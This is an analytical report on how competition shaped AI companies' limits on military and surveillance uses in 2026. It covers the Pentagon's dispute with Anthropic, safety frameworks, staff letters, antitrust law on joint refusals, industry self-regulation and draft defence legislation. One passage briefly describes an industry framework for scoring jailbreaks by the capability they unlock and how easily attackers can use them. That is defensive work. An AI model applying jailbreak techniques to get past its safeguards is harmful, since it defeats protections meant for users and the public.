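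The effect of competition is hardest to separate from the Pentagon's demands in OpenAI's case. On 26 February Altman told staff in a memo that OpenAI would push for the same limits as Anthropic on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance (Nolan 2026, *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’*). A day later OpenAI signed a contract whose published clauses were weaker than those limits. Hegseth's memo had required the any-lawful-use clause in every AI contract since January, so the Pentagon would probably have asked for it even if Anthropic had never existed. But Anthropic's exclusion helps to explain why OpenAI signed that evening. Knowing whether OpenAI would have held out longer without a rival to replace would require its negotiating drafts from before 27 February.

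### Safety rules that depend on competitors

Companies have been more open about rivalry in their safety frameworks, which set out how they test and protect their most powerful models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), updated on 15 April that year, has a section on what happens if another developer releases a dangerously capable model without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it may lower its own requirements in the same area, on three conditions:

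- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to prove it.

According to the framework, the third condition is meant "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". When OpenAI announced the update, it described the clause as a response to changes among leading developers.

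The clause would slow a race but might not stop it. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10, OpenAI's scored 8, and a careless developer released an equally dangerous model whose safeguards scored 3. OpenAI could drop to 4 but not to 3, and another developer with the same clause could then do the same. One careless developer could thus lead both to weaken their safeguards almost to its own level. The main protection is therefore the first condition, which depends on OpenAI's own judgement of overall risk. Five developers could each decide that their own contribution was too small to matter.

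Rivals' conduct also affects decisions under the framework when OpenAI has not invoked the clause, because its internal safety group has to consider the baseline risk from other companies' models whenever it decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it. In 2026 OpenAI still called the framework the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

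In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy removed a promise to pause training if a model's abilities outran the company's safety measures. One executive told TIME, as quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. These are the most direct admissions that rivalry led a vendor to loosen a rule.

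According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic turned some demanding measures, such as strong security against theft of its models, into recommendations for the whole industry. GovAI's first reaction was rather negative, but it noted that Anthropic was not lowering any protection already in place. Anthropic also promised to match a competitor's safeguards if they were more effective and could be adopted at a similar cost. Competitors can therefore push Anthropic's standards up as well as down. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) puts its commitments related to competitors in an appendix, which remained in the July version.

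Neither framework governs what an army or a police force may do with a model. OpenAI's covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, and defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Exceptions for approved customers are in the two companies' usage policies, not in the frameworks. The frameworks are still relevant because they show that leaders at both companies accept the reasoning behind a race to the bottom, which is that restraint achieves little unless rivals show it too.

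Anthropic did not apply that reasoning to its two military limits. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his deadline, and two days later Amodei refused to give up the limits. The argument about competitors applied at least as well to the limits, since the Pentagon could take a forbidden task to xAI. A likely reason is that Anthropic had less to lose by keeping them. A company that stops training while others continue may lose its whole market, whereas by refusing two uses Anthropic would lose one customer and face whatever penalty that customer could impose.

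Little direct evidence shows that a vendor lost a sale because of stricter terms. The best example is still the anonymous claims about Microsoft's failed bid for the Israeli cloud contract.

### What staff could do

Employees can make it harder for a company to drop a limit. As the Pentagon's deadline approached, staff at Google and OpenAI published an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided", which asked their leaders not to let their models be used for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. The Decoder counted nearly 50 signatures from OpenAI and 175 from Google, and by 27 February Nolan reported more than 330 from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including senior research scientists. After the designation the total approached a thousand, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

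The letter accused the Pentagon of dividing the companies by making each fear that a rival would give in, and argued that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand". But in the two-vendor example, knowing a rival's position helps only if the first company to give way takes most of the criticism. The letter could help create that situation, since a company that gave way would face anger from its own staff as well as from outsiders.

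It had limited effect on the contracts. OpenAI signed anyway and afterwards tightened only its surveillance terms. More than 100 Google AI employees had also written to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, asking for the same limits. Later, more than 560 Google employees, including more than 20 directors, vice presidents and senior DeepMind researchers, urged Pichai to refuse classified military work altogether, according to ICT Business' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*. Google still joined the May agreements.

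Google's staff had achieved more in 2018, when about a dozen reportedly resigned over Project Maven and the company let the contract lapse. Resignations are stronger evidence of opposition than signatures because the employee gives up a job and the company loses a skilled worker. Google also faced no threat of exclusion for leaving Maven, whereas in 2026 the Pentagon had just punished Anthropic. Classified work weakens staff pressure too, because employees cannot protest against uses they never hear about. The 560 signatories warned that harmful uses could happen without their knowledge.

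### What customers did

The clearest sign that consumers reacted is that Claude passed ChatGPT on 28 February to become the top free app in the US App Store, according to an article reposted by Lightsource. The ranking does not show how many people switched, and some may have kept ChatGPT or returned to it after a week. Free users bring in little money, so even a large shift among them would not necessarily hurt OpenAI.

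Anthropic overtook OpenAI in number of business customers for the first time in April 2026, according to data from Ramp, a corporate spending company, cited in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Ramp's data covers only its own clients, and the dispute may have had little to do with their choices. Businesses were buying Claude largely for programming, and the same article is about companies worried by the cost. One chief executive told Axios that the risk of businesses moving to cheaper models was "existential", and that some open models were as good and cost less. Customers who would leave over price are unlikely to stay because of a vendor's policy on autonomous weapons.

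### Anthropic's business after its exclusion

Soon after the break, Fortune's *Can Anthropic's CFO sell Wall Street on an AI firm* quoted a description of the dispute as a "nightmare situation" for Anthropic, then valued at $380 billion. By the end of May, investors had valued the company at $965 billion. Its run-rate revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, had grown from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion, according to Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Futurum cautions that Anthropic's accounting makes its revenue look larger than that of companies that report net figures. This affects comparisons with OpenAI much more than it affects the estimate of Anthropic's own growth over those five months.

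Anthropic's growth then slowed. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, after a second-quarter profit of $974 million. The loss came mainly from renting computing power at short notice. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts quarterly growth at about 45% and attributes the slowdown to unpopular model versions, concerns about data retention and a strong new model from OpenAI. The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation on 25 September, too late to explain the weak quarter, which ended five days later.

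The exclusion may still have hurt Anthropic, whose revenue might have grown even faster without the dispute. Judge Lin also blocked the widest measures within a month, so Anthropic's results are a poor guide to what would have happened if every military contractor had dropped Claude.

#### What the filing to go public discloses

In the share-sale prospectus it published on 26 October 2026, Anthropic told investors that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" from Trump's order and the designation (quoted in Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026). The dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and customers might delay purchases, decide against them or demand extra contractual protection, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026).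 Anthropic also warned of "political backlash" over its safety positions (Stanciuc, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, 2026).

These warnings are weaker evidence of damage than they sound. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) points out that companies routinely warn investors about government policy. They do so partly because investors can sue over an omitted risk. The phrase "may experience" does not mean that Anthropic had lost the money.

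The filing also describes an episode that had a larger immediate effect. In June the US Department of Commerce restricted exports of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and Anthropic disabled them for all customers to be sure of complying. The department later lifted the restrictions. The filing lists this and the Pentagon dispute as examples of government action that could hurt the business, but that doesn't establish that one led to the other. Still, the episode gives vendors a reason to hesitate before refusing the government as a customer, because the government can also shut down their sales to everyone else.

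The designation affected other companies too. In May the design software company Figma told investors that it might lose government sales because it had built AI features on Claude for products it sold to federal agencies (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others*, 2026). Anthropic had assured customers that the designation covered only their use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. A company like Figma could accept that and still prefer a supplier without the designation.

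Press reports on the filing give no figure for Anthropic's government revenue, so its Pentagon contract is the nearest measure. The contract was worth no more than about $100 million a year, or about 1% of Anthropic's run-rate revenue at the end of 2025. Sacra, an investment research firm, reports that customers spending at least $100,000 a year brought in $26.1 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, or 74% of Anthropic's revenue. That puts total revenue at about $35 billion, and the contract would have been about 0.3% of it.

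### Who can afford a limit

Supporters of strict limits argue that the limits can pay for themselves by attracting customers and staff. The Internet Governance Project, a research group, points out that an accommodating competitor can immediately undercut a company that holds to its principles. Both happened to Anthropic. OpenAI replaced it at the Pentagon within hours, but Anthropic's sales elsewhere grew more than fivefold in five months.

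The growth suggests that refusing the Pentagon did not drive many customers away. It is poor evidence that the limits won customers, since most of the new revenue came from businesses and programmers with other reasons to buy. Staff may matter more than customers here. The two letters at Google and the one shared with OpenAI show that hundreds of skilled people at rival companies wanted the limits Anthropic kept. A company can hire from that group, though the letters don't show that anyone changed jobs.

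Large private-sector revenue made Anthropic's refusal easier. A hypothetical start-up with $250 million in annual sales would lose 40% of its income by giving up a $100 million-a-year contract, and might have to lay off staff within weeks. It could care about the limit as much as Anthropic did and still give way. A start-up that sells mainly to armies would have even less choice, because the customer that wants the limit removed also provides most of its revenue.

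Private revenue makes it easier for a company to refuse the Pentagon's terms, but is not enough to make it do so. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all had far larger businesses than Anthropic when they accepted "lawful operational use" in May 2026, and losing a Pentagon contract would have cost them a smaller share of their income. They may have had no comparable limit to defend, or may have feared a designation that could extend to their much larger government business.

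Anthropic had other reasons to hold out. It had publicly promised that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position, so a retreat would have been humiliating. It is also a public benefit corporation, which must weigh its stated purpose and the interests of people it affects against shareholders' profits. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a structure in which the founders will keep 50.1% of the votes on most matters after the company goes public. Investors who would prefer the Pentagon's business will be able to sell their shares but not outvote the founders.

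The same filing also suggests how the pressure could grow. Rijo reports that Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing power, about 25 times its revenue over the past year. Its sales must keep rising quickly to pay for that, which leaves it less room to turn away a large customer. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as playing down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also notes that Anthropic will let in outside evaluators even if other companies don't, but will slow its model development only if the whole industry does.

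## What companies could agree among themselves

In the example of a contract worth 200, four vendors would do better if they all kept a limit than if they all dropped it, so they have a reason to make a pact. They would have to settle who joins, what binds them and how they would discover cheating. Cheating is especially hard to discover in military and police work, because vendors can't read each other's contracts and often can't see what the customer does.

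### Five possible forms

| Form | Who joins | What binds them | How cheating comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared list of refused uses | Vendors that sign it | Their public word, or a membership rule | Anyone can compare published policies, but private exceptions stay hidden |
| Standard contract clause | One customer and every vendor that sells to it | Each vendor's own contract | The customer sees every contract; a vendor sees only its own |
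| Promise to keep a limit as long as rivals do | One vendor at first, then any that respond | Reputation | Leaks, lost sales or an outside auditor |
| Publication of contract terms | Any vendor, alone or with others | The vendor's own promise, within secrecy rules | Anyone can read the terms, though not check the use |
| Certifying body | Vendors that apply | The threat of losing the certificate | Inspectors read contracts and test models |

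How well a shared list works depends heavily on which vendors stay outside it. Suppose three of the four vendors sign one, and dropping the limit costs each vendor 80. The fourth drops it, takes the whole contract and gets 120. A signatory that then drops the limit too gets 20 instead of nothing, so the list needs a penalty above 20 to deter the signatories. Even if the penalty works, the fourth vendor still supplies the ministry without the limit.

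With a standard clause, no vendor can win the contract by offering looser terms, provided the customer makes no side deals. But the clause works only for limits that the customer will accept.

Anthropic's offer to slow AI development if the rest of the industry does is a conditional promise of this kind. Felstead, a researcher on AI and antitrust law, writes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that the offer depends on verifying that the other developers have slowed down too. A similar promise about military limits would have been hard to word in February 2026. xAI had already accepted any lawful use, so a promise by Anthropic to keep its limits only while every rival did would have lapsed at once. A vendor could instead promise to keep its limits while a certain number of rivals did, such as two of its three main ones, but it would still need to know what their contracts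 allowed.

Publishing terms makes it harder for vendors to loosen them secretly, which helps if vendors rely on the threat of retaliation, as in the repeated-contract example. But it also lets a customer point to the loosest published terms and ask every other vendor to match them.

A certifying body could inspect contracts confidentially and test the military models that outsiders cannot access. Its inspectors would need security clearances and access to the Pentagon's systems, so the Pentagon could block the scheme by refusing either.

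### What vendors have proposed

OpenAI has come closest to proposing a common standard for military use. When it announced its Pentagon agreement in February 2026, OpenAI said it had asked the department to offer the same terms to all AI companies and to try to settle its dispute with Anthropic. Altman also said publicly that he wanted every lab to have those terms, according to Axios' *OpenAI reaches agreement with Pentagon to use AI models* (2026).

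OpenAI's request that the Pentagon offer the same terms to every vendor would have created a weak minimum standard. The Pentagon could have made that offer and still let a more accommodating vendor sign something looser, and the terms were weaker on paper than Anthropic's two flat bans. The request also suited OpenAI commercially, since a rival bound by the same clauses could not undercut it. Outsiders cannot tell whether the Pentagon agreed, because the full terms of the eight agreements of May 2026 are secret.

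In March OpenAI said that the Pentagon planned a working group of leading AI laboratories, cloud providers and the Pentagon's own policy and operational staff. The group could draft a common clause, but the Pentagon, which is the customer, would be running it.

The natural place for vendors to agree among themselves is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It lists workstreams on biology, cybersecurity, nuclear risks, AI security and safety frameworks, but does not appear to have proposed any limit on military or police use. Its members also share information about vulnerabilities and jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards, under an agreement designed to comply with antitrust law (Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*).

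The Forum's recent work shows what its members find easy to share. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes a method for scoring jailbreaks by how much capability they unlock, how broad that capability is, and how easily an attacker could discover and use the technique. The Forum is taking public comments until 21 December 2026. Jailbreaks threaten every member and blocking them costs little revenue, whereas a joint limit on government customers would cost members sales. Such a limit also would not bind companies outside the Forum, which include SpaceXAI (the maker of Grok), as Just Security notes, and every start-up.

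### Joint refusals under US antitrust law

Antitrust law is also an obstacle to such agreements. In the US, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and violating it is a felony. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", based on whether they promote or suppress competition. They automatically condemn a few kinds, including price-fixing, limits on output and some joint refusals to deal, usually called boycotts. If rival vendors agreed not to supply a model for a certain use, a court could treat the agreement as a limit on output or a boycott.

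#### The engineers and the lawyers

The vendors' natural defence would be that the limit protects the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a defence of this kind. The society's code of ethics barred members from quoting prices until a client had chosen an engineer, and the society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to do cheap, dangerous work. The Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It said the rule of reason covers only effects on competition, and that anyone who thinks competition is harmful in a particular industry should ask Congress for an exemption.

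The same ruling protects a vendor that acts alone. The Court noted that antitrust law does not apply to an engineer who independently refuses to discuss price before understanding the job. Anthropic's refusal in February 2026 was also an independent decision.

The U.S. Supreme Court case *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Assn* (1990) is even closer to the vendors' situation because the customer was a government. About 100 private lawyers handled most of the cases in which the District of Columbia paid for a poor defendant's lawyer. They earned $30 an hour in court and $20 outside it. In September 1983 about 90% of them refused new cases until the city paid more. Within two weeks the courts were close to collapse and the city council had raised the rate to $35.

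The Court was willing to assume that the old fees were unreasonably low and that the increase gave defendants better lawyers, but it still held the boycott illegal. The lawyers argued that they were defending their clients' constitutional right to counsel. The Court replied that excusing boycotts based on sincere constitutional concerns would let government contractors "in nearly all areas" escape antitrust law by relying on their own theories of what the government owed. Vendors that jointly refused surveillance work on Fourth Amendment grounds would be making almost the same argument.

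#### Would a limit on use be different?

The lawyers wanted more money, but the vendors would only be refusing certain uses. In the two-vendor example, an agreement keeps each vendor from losing 40 and leaves the price unchanged. A vendor could therefore argue that the agreement is not about price.

The government could reply that the right to use a model for any lawful purpose is part of what it is buying. The 1978 ruling supports that reply, because it counts quality, service and safety among the things that competition improves. The vendors would also benefit from the agreement. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the Court protected Black residents of Mississippi who boycotted white merchants, partly because they were customers seeking equal treatment and no special advantage. The users who boycotted ChatGPT in 2026 resemble those residents much more than competing vendors would.

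No court has ruled on a joint limit of this kind. Felstead thinks judges might treat some AI safety agreements more leniently, because the harms could be catastrophic and would fall largely on outsiders. He doubts that a company's lawyers would want to test this, since losing could mean triple damages, and state attorneys general can sue regardless of what the federal government decides. A limit on military use faces a further problem, because the Justice Department, which enforces the Sherman Act, is part of the same government that wants the limit removed.

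#### Which forms are safer

Felstead ranks three ways companies could pause AI development by their legal risk, and the same ranking applies to limits on use. Separate decisions, even under public pressure, carry little risk because there is no agreement. Having each company sign its own contract with a shared auditor carries more, and a formal pact among rivals carries the most. The features that would make a pact work, such as notification, verification and penalties, are also the best evidence that an illegal agreement exists.

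On that basis, a vendor is safest publishing its own contract terms. A standard clause is also fairly safe if the customer writes it and offers it to each vendor separately, as OpenAI asked the Pentagon to do. A certifying body is riskier, especially if members promise to refuse business that it has not approved. A shared list is riskiest if members promise to enforce it, but much safer if it is published and each vendor remains free to ignore it.

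Conditional promises have become legally riskier since September 2026. On the 12th, Amodei published an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown, and Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued the four companies, alleging that these exchanges were an illegal agreement (Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026)). Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, points out that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. The case may fail, since agreeing with someone's essay is not the same as making a pact. But a vendor that announced "we will refuse if you do" would give plaintiffs better evidence than those statements did.

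Rival vendors can jointly ask Congress to ban a use, or ask a purchasing agency to put a limit in its standard contract, without much legal risk. The 1990 ruling confirmed that the lawyers' publicity and lobbying were fully protected, and that only their joint refusal to work was illegal.

#### Guidance and exemptions

The US government could reduce the uncertainty by issuing new guidance on cooperation between competitors. The two federal antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on the subject in December 2024, according to the American Action Forum, a policy group. They began an inquiry into new guidance in February 2026 and took comments until 21 May (Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment* (2026)).

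Vendors can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which tells a company whether the department intends to challenge a planned agreement. Singh, writing in ProMarket, notes that the department quickly issued several to medical suppliers that wanted to cooperate during the Covid pandemic, though a letter does not rule out later enforcement. According to Just Security, such reviews often take months. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts consulted about coordinated slowdowns opposed a special exemption but wanted guidance of this kind.

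An antitrust exemption for agreements on use limits looks unlikely. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a U.S. Senate bill from July 2026, would let companies cooperate against threats such as outsiders copying a model's abilities or planting malicious code in it. It would hardly cover an agreement to refuse lawful Pentagon requests. When AI companies asked for a broad exemption to slow development, the Trump administration, according to Law360, called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), who are critics of the administration, also dismiss the request as a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

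### How European law differs

European competition law has a similar ban but leaves more room for a defence. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but exempts those that bring economic or technical benefits, give consumers a fair share of them, restrict competition no more than necessary and leave real competition in place.

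The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors apply this to sustainability agreements, and they count upholding human rights as a sustainability goal. They usually allow companies to adopt a common standard if any competitor may take part, outsiders are free to ignore it, and members may set stricter rules. The published list that vendors are free to exceed would fit these conditions better than a joint refusal.

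The difficult condition is that consumers must receive a fair share of the benefits. The guidelines count benefits to society only if the people who benefit overlap substantially with the product's consumers. Coffee drinkers benefit somewhat from fairer farming, but the people police track do not buy the tracking model. One could argue that residents are the real consumers because they pay for the police, but the Commission has not endorsed that reading for AI.

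A more helpful passage in the guidelines could be the one that places outside Article 101 any agreement whose only purpose is to make companies comply with precise bans in binding treaties that a state fails to enforce. Vendors could use it to agree not to help anyone build biological weapons. It is little help with fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, because no treaty precisely bans them.

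European judges have also been more open to public-interest arguments than the American court was in 1978. In *Wouters* (2002), the EU's Court of Justice let the Dutch bar forbid partnerships between lawyers and accountants, because the bar could reasonably think the rule necessary for the proper practice of law. In 2023 the Court refused to extend this reasoning to agreements whose object is to restrict competition, and a boycott could be such an agreement. American vendors selling to the Pentagon have to worry mainly about American law, so the European rules matter more for vendors that sell to European armies and police forces.

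### What happened in the chemical industry

Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's voluntary code, is the most studied example of industry self-regulation. The industry's trade association started it in 1989, after a series of accidents had lowered public trust, above all the 1984 gas leak that killed thousands in Bhopal, India. Members promised to follow codes on safety and pollution, but in the program's early years the association did not expel those that fell short.

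King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), used government data on toxic releases from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s to compare plants owned by members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program with those of other chemical companies. Members did not reduce their pollution faster than non-members, and on some measures they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit penalties. Companies chose whether to join, so the comparison cannot fully show how the program affected any one company, but it gives no support to the idea that a public promise and peer pressure are enough.

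Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, names three dangers that would also face an AI code. Vendors with poor standards have the most to gain from the reputation that membership brings, members can relax their standards once they have joined, and companies outside the code benefit when it improves the industry's reputation. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, measured this shared reputation in the chemical industry. An accident at one company did more damage to others after a major industry crisis, and less after the industry set up its self-regulatory body. Companies can therefore profit from a code even if it barely changes what they do.

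Responsible Care may have worked better against accidents than against pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. To separate the effect of joining from differences between companies that join and those that don't, they used regulatory pressure over pollution, which made companies more likely to join but should not have affected accidents at a particular plant. They found that membership reduced accidents. One likely reason for the difference is that an explosion injures a company's own workers and closes its own plant, while much of the harm from toxic releases falls on the neighbours. A limit on surveillance is more like a limit on pollution, because it protects people who are strangers to both the vendor and the customer.

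Responsible Care made third-party certification compulsory in 2005, but this did not clearly reduce accidents. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic compared changes in accidents at members' plants with changes elsewhere, using 1,136 facilities between 1996 and 2010, and found no statistically significant effect. Serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a small benefit.

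An insurer and a regulator both back the nuclear operators' scheme that Askell and colleagues cited. The scheme's inspectors rate every American nuclear plant, and the insurer considers the ratings when it sets premiums. AI vendors could copy the inspections and perhaps the insurance. They could not easily copy the regulator's role in enforcing limits on military use, because the government that could punish a vendor for dropping a limit is also the customer asking the vendor to drop it.

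### When the customer goes elsewhere

Even if every member obeyed a pact, customers could still buy from companies outside it. Project Maven continued after Google left, and Palantir became its main software supplier. After some vendors withdrew from facial recognition in 2020, police could still buy it from Clearview AI.

Open-weight models are the hardest to keep from a determined user. An agreement among American vendors could not take back models that people have already downloaded, such as the copies of Llama that Chinese military researchers adapted. Foreign suppliers matter most outside the United States. In a 2019 survey for the Carnegie Endowment, Steven Feldstein linked Chinese companies to AI surveillance technology in 63 countries and American companies in 32. A limit agreed among American vendors would restrict a government less if it could also buy from Chinese companies.

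A refusal can change the outcome when the substitute is worse or takes longer to arrive. OpenAI replaced Anthropic on paper within hours, but Chatham House reported that American forces still used Anthropic's models in strikes on Iran that weekend. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) reported doubts that xAI's Grok could fully replace Claude. If OpenAI and Google had also refused in February, each acting alone, the Pentagon would have had to choose between using a weaker model and negotiating limits. Their refusals would have mattered much less for tasks that Grok or an open-weight model could do well enough.

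Whether a worse substitute is good enough depends on the use. Suppose a police force wants to screen the messages of a million residents, of whom 100 are planning an attack. A leading model finds all 100 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, or about 1,000 people. An open-weight substitute also finds all 100 but wrongly flags 1%, or about 10,000. If detectives can check 2,000 people a month, they need about two weeks to check everyone the leading model flags and five months to check everyone the substitute flags. If the leading vendor refuses, the project could be too slow to be worth running.

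Refusing could also backfire. If the police use the substitute model and skip the checks, ten times as many innocent people come under suspicion. A vendor that refuses on principle may accept that risk, but one that refuses to protect residents has to consider which model the police would use next and whether anyone would check its results.

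## What legislation and treaties could fix as a minimum

A pact among vendors breaks down when the customer buys from someone outside it. A law that binds the customer avoids this weakness because it applies whichever vendor the customer uses. Suppose a statute bars the ministry in the two-vendor example from tracking people without a warrant. The ministry then gains nothing by choosing a vendor that allows such tracking, so it splits its contract of 200 equally whatever the vendors' policies are. Each vendor gets 100 if it keeps its limit and 60 if it drops it, because dropping the limit still costs 40. Neither vendor has a reason to drop its limit, whatever it expects the other to do.

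Such a law also covers software outside any vendor's control, such as an open-weight model or a program that the ministry wrote itself. For example, a 1972 treaty bans biological weapons and US law makes developing them a crime, so that limit applies to every vendor, even under a contract for "any lawful use".

The calculation assumes that the ministry obeys the law. Suppose instead that it obeys with probability *q*, and otherwise secretly gives the whole contract to whichever vendors have dropped the limit. If the other vendor keeps its limit, a vendor that drops its own expects 100*q* + 200(1 − *q*) − 40, or 160 − 100*q*. This is less than the 100 it would get by keeping the limit if *q* is above 0.6. With four vendors, the threshold is about 0.73. The law can therefore protect vendors' limits even if the ministry sometimes breaks it, but not if the ministry usually does.

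### The Senate committee's draft

The main American vehicle for such a limit is the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets Pentagon policy each year and is one of the few bills Congress reliably passes. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft for fiscal 2027 on 10 June 2026 and approved it by 18 votes to 9.

*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that the Senate committee's draft defense bill would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The phrase comes from DoD Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon can rewrite by itself, but only Congress could change the requirement once it was in statute. The difference mattered immediately because President Trump had ordered the Pentagon on 5 June to update the directive within 90 days and to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment"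 of AI. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that the committee's text would effectively override that order. The override would be only partial, however, because a loosened directive could keep the same flexible phrase.

The committee therefore specified that operators must be able to supervise a weapon, intervene, end an attack and take manual control if something fails. The weapon must send them adequate data and keep records of how it selected targets. These rules would make autonomous weapons easier to supervise without prohibiting them. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy. Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026) reports that the draft provides for a new military command for autonomous systems.

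The committee's language largely follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill by Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The bill would have the Pentagon sort weapons and other AI systems into two levels of risk and review each system before prototyping and again before use. Approval would last three years. The under secretary for research and engineering alone would decide, and would have to consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff only before use. The current directive requires three senior approvals at each stage. The main check on autonomous weapons would therefore lie with an office whose job includes developing them. Emil Michael held the under secretary's post when he was pressing Anthropic to accept any lawful use.

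The bill would exempt several kinds of weapon from review, including mines and supervised systems that intercept sudden attacks. The secretary could also exempt a weapon that operates without continuous monitoring if he finds it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives, notifies Congress and hears no objection from a defence committee within 30 days. A court might not enforce such an objection, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress generally cannot overturn executive decisions without passing a law. The bill's separate ban on autonomous lethal force without appropriate human judgment would still apply to exempted weapons.

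#### Testing, incidents and nuclear launch

The Pentagon's independent testing office would have to check that systems work in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. The Arms Control Association points out that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Without enough staff to do this testing, the office would leave the under secretary relying on data from the programmes under review.

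The committee would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The American strike on an Iranian school on the first day of the war suggests why this could help. Some people speculated that Claude had played a part, but O'Shaughnessy and Oyer cite the technology scholar Kevin Baker, who blamed out-of-date information in Palantir's Maven system that still marked the school as part of a military compound. If the repository listed out-of-date data as a cause, the Pentagon could look for the same fault elsewhere. The public would benefit less because it would probably not see most entries.

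The draft's clearest rule prohibits using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It does not prohibit using AI to choose nuclear targets, a use that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed to ban in a separate bill on 2 June. Under the committee's rule, a model could still draw up the list of targets from which a president chooses.

#### The surveillance clause

The Coons–Reed bill would forbid using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States without a warrant, "regardless of the origin of the data used", which would cover data bought from brokers. But it exempts "activities conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law". If no other law stops the Pentagon from buying location records for 20 million phones, the exemption could allow it to profile their owners. The bill's wording is therefore weaker than the ban on these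 uses that Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reported from the draft.

Tillipman found the same problem in the opening words of OpenAI's March amendment. Courts try to avoid readings that leave a clause with no effect, so a judge might decide that the exemption covers only surveillance that some other statute specifically authorises, such as collection under FISA. But this kind of surveillance rarely reaches a judge. The Arms Control Association considers the committee's protections less specific than those in the other Democratic senators' bills, including Elissa Slotkin's.

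### The House text and the rival bills

| Text | Human role in the use of force | What else it would add |
|---|---|---|
| Senate committee | "Appropriate levels of human judgment", with the ability to supervise and stop | Ban on AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons; testing rules; incident repository |
| House | The Pentagon rewrites its own policy within a year and preserves commanders' responsibility | Reporting of AI incidents and vulnerabilities |
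| Schiff | A designated commander has "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control" | Limits on drones that lose contact; detailed targeting records |
| Kelly and Subramanyam | People can supervise, intervene in or end the use of force | Senate committee adopted substantial portions |

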